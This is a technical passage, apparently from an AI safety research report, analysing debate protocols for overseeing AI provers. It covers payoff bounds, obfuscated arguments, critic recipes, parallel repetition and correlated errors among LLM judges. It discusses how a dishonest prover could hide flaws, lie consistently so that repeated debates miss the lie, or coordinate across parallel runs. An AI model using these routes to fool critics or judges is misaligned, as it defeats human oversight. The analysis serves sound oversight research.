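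This bound covers the worst possible prover, and particular estimators can be much smaller. In the primality example, the estimator just spreads its doubt evenly over the intervals. AISI asks whether anyone can remove some of the factors or show that they are necessary, and whether a protocol could work with less extra computing power for the estimator. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* would allow the estimator to use polynomially more compute than the prover. That is a mild condition in complexity theory, but whether anyone can afford to train the estimator depends on the exponent and the constants.

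The method that proves the estimator exists can't be used to find it in practice, because each adjustment to the probabilities requires comparing them with the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their algorithm "cannot be run" and need it only to show that the finished estimator would be small. AISI suspects that an exponential-time construction is unavoidable in general, and invites researchers to prove this or to find natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version works.

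Training therefore has to find the estimator some other way. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, raised this issue in the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving when he asked whether Barnes's worry was that the mere existence of small estimators is too weak to matter in practice. Under the older rules, no efficient critic could beat an obfuscated argument, whereas the theorem shows that one exists here for any fixed prover, at least in the asymptotic sense of "efficient". The theorem doesn't show whether gradient descent on a neural network gets within a few millionths of that critic's performance, and the safety case sketch offers only weak evidence on this. It notes that Stackelberg equilibria can be computed in linear time for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. It also warns that turning what a model has learned from examples into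 explicit arguments might require very large trees, which would slow training further.

### Can the prover's payoff show that training worked?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. If the models can break their arguments into stable subclaims that they know how to answer, an honest prover earns about R. If they can't, the payoff falls below a known threshold.

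The upper bound from the derivation shows how much the payoff reveals. Rearranged, and with α now standing for the estimator's slack alone, it becomes

γ ≤ 1 − V/R + (η + α)/R.

Suppose the measured payoff V is 98% of R, and η and the estimator's slack are each 1% of R. The prover is then wrong on at most 2% + 2% = 4% of questions. The developer can use this bound without knowing how close the prover is to its best play.

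A low payoff is easy to interpret because it means the prover isn't earning what an honest prover with stable arguments would. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found low payoffs when they trained language models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60% for the smallest model, and the prover's reward stayed negative or close to zero. A developer relying on the payoff would have correctly rejected these models. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but their models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Their result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to get started than that trained debaters stop improving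 just short of the required slack.

A high payoff is harder to interpret, because it can come from an honest prover or a weak estimator. In a five-level debate with ρ = 4, R is about 0.00024. A prover that answers every question wrongly, but wins a full point at the human check once in about 4,200 debates, also earns 98% of R. If the payoff is clearly above R + η, the developer at least knows that the estimator is playing badly, since the estimator in the soundness theorem would have kept the prover's payoff below that level. If the payoff is close to R, the developer can't draw any conclusion without knowing the estimator's slack, which the payoff was supposed to make unnecessary to know.

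Freezing the prover and training the estimator further would give a lower bound on that slack. The safety case sketch proposes diminishing returns from training as evidence that training has settled. But if improvements smaller than 0.0001 don't show up on the training curve, the curve can look flat while the slack is still about 40 times too large.

Measuring such small differences also takes many debates. Suppose the final bet is typically on a subclaim with a 1% chance of being false, so that the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of about 0.1. To bring the standard error of the average payoff down to 2.4 in a million, the developer would need about 1.7 billion debates, and for ten levels about 1.8 × 10¹⁵. Telling a prover that is always right from one that is always wrong takes far fewer debates. If the estimator played well, about 670,000 debates would separate the two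 by two standard errors with five levels, and about 700 billion would with ten.

The human judge's verdicts have to be just as accurate. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a subclaim to which the estimator has correctly given a probability near zero. If the prover can steer one debate in 4,096 to such a subclaim, it gains as much as it would by answering every question correctly. An estimator could try to predict the judge's mistakes instead of the truth. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner argued that this defense fails when the judge's biases are inconsistent with one another, because the prover can then catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself. Irving replied that such biases could also spoil a full evaluation of the argument, in which judges examine every branch, and that some protocols may withstand certain kinds of systematic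 error.

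## Can a protocol ask less of its players?

Prover-estimator debate needs a critic fitted to the particular prover it faces, and in deep arguments both players have to score within a few millionths of a point of what their best play would earn. Two other protocols give the critic a simpler job. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic redoes the prover's work and points to a mistake. In a protocol from 2026, the critic follows a fixed procedure and doesn't need to know which of the prover's statements are false.

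### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for tasks that a person could check step by step, given enough time. It is called "doubly-efficient" because the honest debater and the judge must both be efficient. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

The debaters start from an agreed procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The prover writes down the result of every step. The critic carries out the same procedure and names one step that it claims the prover got wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses, and the prover wins if the step is correct.

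If the prover's answer is wrong, at least one written step doesn't follow from the steps before it, since otherwise the procedure would have led to the right answer. A critic that has run the procedure can find such a step at the first place where its record differs from the prover's. This takes roughly T log T operations, not much more than solving the problem directly. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest prover, because it can't make a wrong step right. The prover also can't obfuscate, because to claim that a huge number is prime for lack of factors, it would have to write out the entire search for factors.

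An honest debater always wins this game, so if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, lying lowers the prover's score by a full point when the critic plays well. The general bound on lying then becomes 2α. With a slack of 0.01, the prover can lie on at most 2% of questions, however long the argument is.

People don't always give the same verdict, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for noisy judgment. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters jointly draw a random number to decide the outcome. The critic can stop the debate at any step and have human raters test the stated probability. An honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time and a dishonest one at most 2/5, which leaves a reward gap of 0.2. With that gap, a slack of 0.01 allows lies on up to 10% of questions.

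The number of ratings in this version grows with K² but not with T, where K limits how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average answer in a population, which hardly changes if a few people answer differently, with whether an odd number of people said yes, which a single person can reverse. Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof call for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so a number of human judgments that stays constant as T grows may still be large. Much smaller constants are probably possible.

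The main drawback is the length of the argument. In a tree with five levels and ten subclaims per claim, the prover has to write out 100,000 leaves. With 90 subclaims per claim, the number rises to 5.9 billion. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this would require an AI system that writes software to document every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Cross-examination saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. *Debate is efficient with your time*, for example, measures efficiency only by the bits that the judge reads and puts no limit on the length of the transcript.

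A long transcript also gives an honest prover many chances to make a mistake. To have a 99% chance of writing 100,000 steps without one, it must average no more than about one mistake per ten million steps. The protocol allows more slack than prover-estimator debate, but debaters may still find it hard to stay within that slack when the argument is long.

### A critic with a recipe

Li and colleagues return to recursive debate, in which the prover develops only one branch of the argument. Everyone agrees in advance on the depth d, a limit ρ on how fragile each step may be, and a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. The prover answers the question, and each level of the debate then has three steps:

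1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and commits to an answer, true or false, for each. If those answers don't imply its answer to the current claim under the agreed rule, it loses at once.
2. The critic calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the step. If this is above ρ, the prover loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The prover must now defend the answer it gave to that subclaim.

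After the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover wins if the verdict matches its answer.

The calculation is the linear program for fractional block sensitivity, which minimizes the total weight of the subclaims while keeping the weight of every sensitive block at least 1. The critic picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover says that 60 of 90 papers support a claim, the sensitivity is 4, and the critic picks one of the 60 at random. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support it, the sensitivity is 50, so with a limit of 4 the prover loses without anyone opening a paper.

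The obfuscated argument about primes fails in the same way. A prover that splits the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and says none contains a factor makes a claim with a sensitivity of 1,000. The critic can reject it without knowing where the factors are. An honest prover would say the number is composite and cite, for example, ten runs of the Miller–Rabin test that each show this. Any one run would be enough, so the sensitivity is 1.

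An honest prover with a stable argument wins whatever the critic does, provided it can answer all the subclaims it is asked about. With five levels of ten subclaims, it must give 50 answers rather than 100,000. The critic solves five linear programs, each with ten weights and at most 1,023 sensitive blocks. With 90 subclaims instead of ten, there could be about 10²⁷ blocks, so the critic would have to use some regularity in the rule, such as a majority vote treating all papers alike.

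### Why some runs must expose a lie

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is false and the prover passes both checks. Let F be the set of subclaims that it answered wrongly.

F can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would imply the correct answer to the claim. Correcting every answer in F would reverse the conclusion, so F is a sensitive block. Its weight is therefore at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. So the critic picks a subclaim in F with probability at least 1/ρ, and the prover then has to defend another false answer.

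The same reasoning applies at the next level, whatever has happened so far, and the critic doesn't need to know which answers are false. After d levels, with probability at least 1/ρ^d, the prover either has lost or is defending a false answer in front of the human judge.

### What a dominant strategy buys

The recipe is the same against every prover, whereas in prover-estimator debate a new prover may need a new estimator. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, but they cite no training results to support it.

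The recipe is a dominant strategy for the critic in the repeated version of the debate, where it catches a lie almost every time. It is not dominant in a single run, because a critic that knows which subclaim is false does better by picking it.

A developer may not need to train the critic. The recipe uses only the agreed rule and the prover's answers, so an ordinary program could carry it out. The program would follow the recipe exactly and couldn't lose the ability to catch lies when they become rare.

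A program can't easily check that the subclaims bear on the claim in the way the rule assumes. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this, and they let the rule reject any breakdown that is hard to verify. The proof depends on this requirement because if a prover can pass off a list of true but irrelevant statements as support for a false claim, F is empty and no amount of sampling will find an error. Guan and Hou found evidence of this danger in small models trained in prover-estimator debate, which often offered subclaims with little connection to the original claim.

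The guarantee also holds for each question separately, not only on average. A false answer has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing, however rare the question is.

This limits the damage from questions whose true answer has no stable argument. On those questions, an honest prover loses at once, while a lie backed by a stable-looking argument may survive most single runs. The prover therefore probably learns to lie on them, but its reward for honesty on other questions doesn't change. If such questions make up 1% of all questions, they add at most one percentage point to the share of lies. The theorem about prover-estimator debate requires them to be much rarer if the honest prover can't recognize them.

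### How much a lie costs in one run

The theorem on catching lies implies a bound on lying, although Li and colleagues don't state one. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose every question has a stable argument that the prover can make. Honesty then earns 1. A prover that lies on a fraction γ of questions earns at most 1 − γ/ρ^d against the recipe. If it is within α of its best play, then

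γ ≤ αρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^d is 1,024. At a slack of 0.01, the bound doesn't limit lying at all, and at a slack of 0.0001, it allows lies on about 10% of questions. If the developer also trains the critic, and the critic has the same slack, the bound doubles.

The next table compares the three protocols for an argument with these values and ten subclaims per claim.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Recipe with a programmed critic |
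|---|---|---|---|
| What the prover writes | 100,000 leaves | 50 subclaims | 50 subclaims |
| Work for the critic | Redo the whole argument | Up to about 4.5 × 10²² × the question's length | Five small linear programs |
| Slack that keeps lies to 5% | 0.025 | 0.0000024 | 0.000049 |

The recipe thus tolerates about 20 times as much slack as prover-estimator debate and greatly reduces the critic's work. But the slack still has to shrink exponentially with depth, and other errors can easily obscure a penalty of 1/1,024 per lie. If a model that stands in for the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest prover loses about 1% of its debates, ten times the penalty a lie may carry. These errors also hurt a liar, so they don't by themselves make lying the better strategy. Lying becomes better if false answers let the prover choose leaves that the judge accepts just 0.1 percentage points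 more often.

The 1/ρ^d figure is a minimum for a critic that cannot tell which subclaims are false. A trained critic can often do better. If it recognizes a false subclaim 90% of the time at each level, it reaches a false leaf in 59% of five-level debates. If it tosses a coin before each debate to decide whether to use its own judgment or the recipe, it catches such lies about 30% of the time and still has at least a 1/2,048 chance of catching any other. This does not hurt honest provers, because they win against every critic. Provers would lose far more often when they told lies the critic can recognize, so the very small slack would matter only for obfuscated lies.

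### Running the debate many times

Li and colleagues make up for the low catch rate by repeating the debate. The table below shows how many runs are needed to catch a lie with 99% probability if each run catches it with the guaranteed minimum probability.

| Depth | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 72 | 459 |
| 5 | 146 | About 4,700 | About 460,000 |
| 10 | About 4,700 | About 4.8 million | About 46 billion |

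These figures assume that the judge doesn't repeat the same mistake across runs. Whether repetition is worthwhile depends on how much work it would take to check every leaf instead. A five-level tree with 90 papers per step and ρ = 4 has 5.9 billion leaves, so 4,700 runs take far less work. If every step is a conjunction of ten subclaims, the tree has only 100,000 leaves, and checking them all takes less work than 460,000 runs.

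Not every run has to use human time. A critic that can predict the judge's verdicts could go through thousands of runs without the judge and submit only one that ends in an answer it believes to be false, so the judge would decide a single question. However, the critic would have to learn to predict verdicts well, and it can lose that skill.

### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better within the same framework. They treat the critic and the judge as one checker, which sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to the prover as much as it likes, and can ask for the human verdict on m leaves. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whatever the verdicts are, needs

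m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, five levels and 99% reliability, the limit is about 1,000 verdicts. The protocol's 4,700 runs are within a factor of five of this.

The proof starts from a tree in which the prover's claim is true. Reversing the verdicts at certain sets of leaves would make the claim false, and these sets are so spread out that one can draw a set at random and have each leaf belong to it with probability at most 1/ρ^d. A checker that looks at m leaves then has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking inside the drawn set, so there is at least one fixed set for which its chance is also at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the verdicts in that set makes the claim false, but the checker sees the same evidence as before unless it looks there.

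Therefore, if the critic and judge together look at only one leaf, a lie can lower the liar's expected payoff by as little as 1/ρ^d in a win-or-lose debate, whatever the rules. A designer can increase this loss only by having them look at more leaves. Doubly-efficient debate does this by having the critic work out the expected human verdict at every leaf, although the judge examines only one step.

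The bound holds only if every leaf is a different question. If the leaves were all the same question, one verdict would answer them all. The bound also treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can learn a verdict only by asking a human for it.

### Opening the black box

Much stronger methods would be available if human judgment were a known computation. A classical theorem shows that a single prover can convince a fast judge of any true PSPACE statement without a critic, but the method requires rewriting the computation as polynomials. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do this for human judgment, since it would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

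*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies what a single prover can do when the judge also needs answers from an outside source, such as a human expert or a database. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation in this setting. If the source's answers are random and the result depends on all of them, the judge has to check every one.

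They obtain positive results in two special cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The prover uses a cryptographic fingerprint to commit to the full list of questions and answers, then gives a short proof that this list leads to the claimed output. The judge asks to see about 1/ε randomly chosen entries and checks them against the source. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong, so the judge will probably find one. This removes the critic and its slack, although the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

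The method keeps human judgment as a black box, but its drawbacks show why debate is still attractive. The prover has to carry out the entire computation, as in doubly-efficient debate, and everyone must agree on that computation in advance. The method also becomes less robust as the tree gets deeper. In the five-level tree with 90 papers per step, a false conclusion requires wrong answers at only one leaf in 7,776. A judge who picks leaves uniformly would need about 36,000 checks to find a wrong answer with 99% probability, compared with 4,700 runs of the recipe, which concentrates on the papers that matter.

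The other case of Chen and colleagues relies on the source's structure. If the source is a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs only one query, even when the computation is fragile. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a prover that misreports even one answer would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random point. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the random point usually doesn't correspond to a real entry, and a person has no consistent answer to a question that lies between two meaningful ones. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards handling sources that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

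Debate may benefit from a more modest structure. Human verdicts on related questions resemble one another, and language models can predict many of them, whereas the lower bound allows any pattern of verdicts. Li and colleagues also suggest using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or the prover's own computing limits. In the recipe, the critic chooses where the debate goes but never presents its own evidence. UK AISI asks whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without also bringing back obfuscated arguments.

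## Does repeating a debate remove the errors?

A developer can repeat a debate in case one run misses a lie. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on this for its most important outputs. An AI agent writes a research paper in an offline datacentre, and the developer trains a version of the same model as a checker, which debates the paper n times. The developer uses the paper only if it is judged true in all n debates. The sketch doesn't specify n. About five runs would be plenty if they were independent, but they aren't, because they all use the same debaters.

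### Averaging, filtering and batch rewards

Repetition can average out noise. In *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat debate as a game that the players repeat for many independent rounds. They argue that noise can decide a single round, but the more knowledgeable and truthful player should win most rounds in a long series. In the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater wins at least 60% of its debates. At 60%, it would win a majority of 101 independent runs about 98% of the time.

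The rule in the safety case sketch filters claims, and it affects the risk of accepting a false claim differently from the risk of rejecting a true one. Suppose a false claim has a 10% chance of surviving one debate, a true claim has a 5% chance of losing one, and the debates are independent.

| Debates | False claims accepted if all must pass | True claims rejected if all must pass | False claims accepted by majority | True claims rejected by majority |
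|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 23% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 37% | 0.09% | 0.003% |

Requiring a claim to pass all five debates lets through only one in 100,000 false claims, but it also rejects 23% of true ones. A developer who fears sabotage may accept that loss of useful research. Requiring four passes is a compromise that accepts 0.05% of false claims and rejects 2.3% of true ones.

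A developer can also use repetition in training by rewarding the prover for a batch of debates. In the sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues with five levels and ρ = 4, a lie may lower the prover's expected score by only 1/1,024 of a point per run. If the prover earns its point only when its answer survives all 1,024 runs, a lie lowers its expected score by at least 0.63 of a point. With a programmed critic and a slack of 0.01, the prover can then lie on at most 1.6% of questions, whereas the same slack in single runs doesn't limit lying.

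Judging errors undo much of this gain. If the judge wrongly rejects a random 1% of claims, an honest prover almost never passes all 1,024 runs. The best batch size is then about 95, a lie may lose the prover only 0.034 of a point, and the bound on lying rises to 29%.

A batch can also cover many different questions. In noisy doubly-efficient debate, a prover that lies on 10% of questions might win 58% of its debates, instead of the 60% an honest prover would win. If the developer rewards a prover only for winning at least 59% of a batch of 10,000 debates, the honest prover earns the reward about 98% of the time and the lying prover about 2%. But each reward takes 10,000 debates and doesn't show which answers were lies. Neither kind of batch helps when the critic cannot rebut a lie, because the prover then wins the whole batch.

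### Why the errors stop falling

Let m(x) be the probability that a false answer x survives one debate. If the runs can't influence one another, x survives n of them with probability m(x)ⁿ. The overall miss rate is the average of m(x)ⁿ across false answers, which is at least the nth power of the average m(x) and equals it only if every false answer is equally easy to catch.

The next table compares two sets of false answers. A single debate misses 10% of each set. In the first set, every answer has a 10% chance of surviving each run of the debate. In the second, 2% of the answers survive every run, and the rest each have about an 8% chance of surviving a given run.

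| Debates that must all pass | All answers equally easy to catch | 2% of answers fool every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0004% |

After five debates, the second miss rate is about 2,000 times the first, and further debates hardly change the second rate. A developer can't tell the two sets apart by testing each answer once, but can by testing the same answers twice.

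*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple common-cause model of this problem. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and each voter errs with probability r. Otherwise, each errs with probability p. In either case, the voters err independently. The 2% of answers that fool every run correspond to q = 2% and r = 100%.

If r is 90%, a majority of nine voters is wrong 99.9% of the time during a shared failure, so voting makes matters worse. Requiring an answer to pass every debate still helps, because all nine miss the lie only 39% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as voters are added, the error of a majority approaches the probability that shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the improvement. Requiring every debate to pass can reduce the error further, down to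 the share of false answers that are certain to survive. In practice, false answers that nearly always survive also remain, since a lie with a 99% chance of surviving each debate takes 459 debates to catch with 99% probability. By then, the 5% rejection rate in the earlier example would have eliminated essentially every true claim.

Slack in the critic's policy can cause the same error every time a debate is repeated. Even when the average slack is small, there may be a rare question on which the critic cannot rebut a lie in any run.

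### What the runs share

Repeated debates usually use the same model weights. A new random seed changes which of its likely objections the critic raises, but rarely produces one it has never learned to make. The checker in the safety case sketch starts from the same model as the agent that wrote the paper, so the two may share blind spots. Using separately trained models removes this cause of shared errors, but models that learned from the same textbooks and websites may still make the same mistakes.

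Some flaws are too hard for any copy to find. In the obfuscated argument about primes, a few thousand runs with random guesses would find the flaw if the argument were one level deep. But each split into a thousand intervals narrows the search by only about ten binary digits. If the factors are 1,000 binary digits long, the argument has about 100 levels, and a run that guesses at every level has a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of success, so the runs can all fail even if they are fully independent.

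A prover may also lie consistently. If it has learned that a certain false answer wins, it will give that answer in most runs and support it with similar arguments. Training under the rule that every debate must pass strengthens this tendency. A lie that survives 90% of debates survives five in a row only 59% of the time, so the prover does better with lies that the critic can never refute. The rule removes many lies, but when one run misses a remaining lie, the other runs tend to miss it too.

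The debaters aren't the only common cause, since the same judges, or the same model of them, usually decide every run.

### What complexity theory proves

Repetition is simplest to analyze when the runs happen one after another. If every run catches a lie with probability at least c, regardless of what happened in earlier runs, the lie survives n runs with probability at most (1 − c)ⁿ. The thousands of runs in the sampling protocol work this way because the critic makes fresh random choices each time. Doing the runs in parallel saves time, but a prover that sees several runs at once can coordinate its answers across them.

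Uriel Feige devised a game that shows how, and *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) analyzes it. The game has two cooperating provers, here called Carol and Dave, who can't communicate once it starts. A referee gives each a random bit. To win, both must name the same person and state that person's bit correctly. They can agree in advance to name Carol, but Dave has to guess her bit, so they win half the time.

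Now the referee plays two copies at once. Carol and Dave agree to assume that her bit in the first game equals his bit in the second. Both name Carol in the first game and Dave in the second. Carol gives her first-game bit as both answers, and Dave gives his second-game bit as both. They win both games if the assumption is true, which happens half the time, and lose both otherwise. Independent play would win both only a quarter of the time. Their chance of winning each game is still one half, but their mistakes now coincide, which is what a liar needs when every run must pass.

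Ran Raz proved in 1995 that if two cooperating provers can't communicate and can't win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning all n copies played in parallel falls exponentially with n. It may fall more slowly than it would if the games were independent.

In debate, the provers are opponents. Feige and Joe Kilian showed that a game with competing provers can decide every problem in PSPACE even if the referee questions each prover only once. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* studies a quantum version of these short games, in which the referee runs k copies in parallel and accepts only if all of them accept. If a false claim survives one copy with probability at most s and a true claim fails with probability at most c, then a false claim survives all k copies with probability at most sᵏ, and a true one fails with probability at most kc. As with the safety case's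 rule, adding copies lowers the first bound but raises the second. With c = 5% and five copies, the bound on the probability of rejecting a true claim is 25%, close to the 23% for independent runs.

The copies also need enough fresh randomness. *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition* (2016) describes another result of Feige and Kilian, about games whose copies reuse most of their random bits. For some of these games, the provers' chance of winning every copy doesn't fall as the referee adds copies. A developer who gives the critic the same random seed in each run should therefore not expect repetition to help much.

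Parallel repetition can fail even with fresh randomness for arguments, which are protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) recounts that Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor proved that repetition works for three-message arguments. But for any number of copies n, they also built a four-message argument in which a cheating prover wins all n copies half the time, as often as it wins one. Pietrzak and Wikström later built a single protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies, as described in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025).

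Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, explain that these failures occur because the prover can take information from the verifier in one copy and use it in another. A novice playing two chess masters, one as White and the other as Black, can do something similar by copying each master's moves onto the other board. This depends on the verifier having secrets. If the verifier sends only random numbers, the error falls exponentially with the number of copies. They prove that encrypting the messages also solves the problem. If a cheating prover wins one copy with probability ε, it wins all k encrypted copies with probability at most εᵏ plus a negligible term.

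A developer of AI debaters can more simply run each debate in isolation, so that no debater sees what happens in another run. Carol and Dave would lose their advantage if each had to answer one game without seeing their bit in the other. But isolation doesn't remove the floor, because these theorems assume a protocol that catches every false claim with some minimum probability, and a critic that is only nearly optimal on average may never catch some false claims.

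### Sampling one model again

Experiments on language models show how often separate attempts fail together, but they mostly measure single answers or verdicts. This makes them indirect evidence about debates, where a critic's objection might expose an error that a vote would miss.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero, where its output hardly varies, and three times at a higher, more random temperature. Li and Hai estimated how strongly two voters' errors are related, on a scale where 1 means they always share a cause. The median for repeated samples from one model was 1.00. Taking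 the majority of three samples brought almost no improvement.

Reasoning before answering can make repeated mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, without changing the weights. The models answered each problem eight times. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model agreed 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Agreement rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning, so the net effect on voting was small.

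When a model prefers a wrong answer, extra samples make a vote more likely to choose it, an effect that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes. The voting system with which Meyerson and colleagues solved the Towers of Hanoi is a useful example because it votes on every step. In their formula, a correct answer with probability p reaches a lead of k votes over a single rival with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

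If p is 40%, the vote picks the correct answer 23% of the time with a lead of three and 2% of the time with a lead of ten, so a single such step can make a million-step solution fail.

Most errors in their task were occasional slips rather than consistent mistakes. They ran the GPT-4.1 mini model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. Repeating a debate should likewise help with a critic's occasional lapses much more than with its misconceptions.

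### Using different models

Errors are less correlated between different models than between runs of the same model, but they are still far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Replacing weak debaters with stronger ones may therefore remove some errors but make the rest harder to catch by repeating the debate.

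Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. In their theoretical model, if five critics with this correlation each miss a false claim 10% of the time, all five miss it about 1% of the time, a thousand times the rate for independent critics. With an unlimited number of critics, a majority would still be wrong about 5% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar shortfall with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the models' errors were so correlated that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their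 errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence.

How often models share an error depends heavily on the subject, because widespread misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer, while miscalculations tend to produce different ones. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used four models from different families to choose among twelve solutions written by one of them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the panel chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the twelve solutions. The whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer for none of the competition problems, 3% of graduate science questions, and 14% of a broad set of questions with up to ten options.

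A debate among different models may find correct answers that a vote would miss. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Under the rule that an answer must pass every debate, one critic that knows the right answer can block a false one, provided it can also convince the judge.

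The same rule lets a mistaken critic block a true answer. In Kohli's test, all nine models were correct on only 29% of the items, so giving each of them an unconditional veto would reject far too many true answers. In a debate, the prover can reply to a bad objection, so critics with different training should block fewer true answers than this figure suggests.

### Changing the decomposition

Breaking down a claim in different ways may help where new seeds don't, because a critic that misses a flaw in one argument may notice it in another. But a new procedure helps only if it changes which errors the model makes, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) compares two procedures in which language models generated plans for multi-step tasks and a majority vote chose one. With Qwen3.5-9B, the vote failed under both procedures on 15 tasks,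 and it chose the same wrong plan on 14 of them. With GPT-4o mini, whose candidate plans differed more between the procedures, one procedure repeated the other's wrong plan on only 5 of 22 tasks.

Assigning roles can have a larger effect. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives models roles such as minimalist, skeptic and explorer. The correlation between their successes fell to about −0.15, so one model tended to succeed where another failed. But the system chose among their answers by running code or checking the results of actions, and debate is meant for questions that can't be tested this way. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt to make errors less correlated, though they didn't need to do this for their puzzle.

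In a debate, the developer also has to control who chooses the decomposition. A dishonest prover will choose one that hides the flaw, and may hide it equally well in the next one. The developer could instead have a separate model propose several decompositions and require the prover to defend its answer under each. This would also make the task harder for an honest prover, which may have a stable argument under only one of them.

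Developers can measure whether any of these changes works by planting false claims and counting how many survive every run. Li and Hai's results suggest that such measurements are useful. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of their items, then used them to predict how committees would do on the other half. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% when they assumed independent errors. But the measured floor may be too low, because lies from a prover trained to deceive the same critics would probably survive every run more often than planted ones do.

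## Can learning by repeated play get close enough to optimal?

Rerunning a finished debate tends to reproduce the same mistakes, but training changes the debaters between debates, so a critic that misses a lie at first may later learn to catch it. Learning theory measures this progress by regret, the gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned by playing differently. When both debaters have low regret, their average play is close to equilibrium. But reaching that point can take very many rounds, and the debaters' final policies may be much worse than their average play.

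### From low regret to equilibrium

A player's external regret is how much more reward it would have earned by using the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, in every round. In the lying game, a lie earns the prover −0.2 against a careful critic and +0.2 against a careless one. Suppose that over 100 rounds the prover lies ten times, and the critic is careful in 75 rounds, including five of the ten with lies. Both players finish with 0. A critic that was always careful would have earned 2, so the critic's regret is 2, or 0.02 per round. The prover has no regret, because always being honest would also have earned 0 and always lying would have lost 10.

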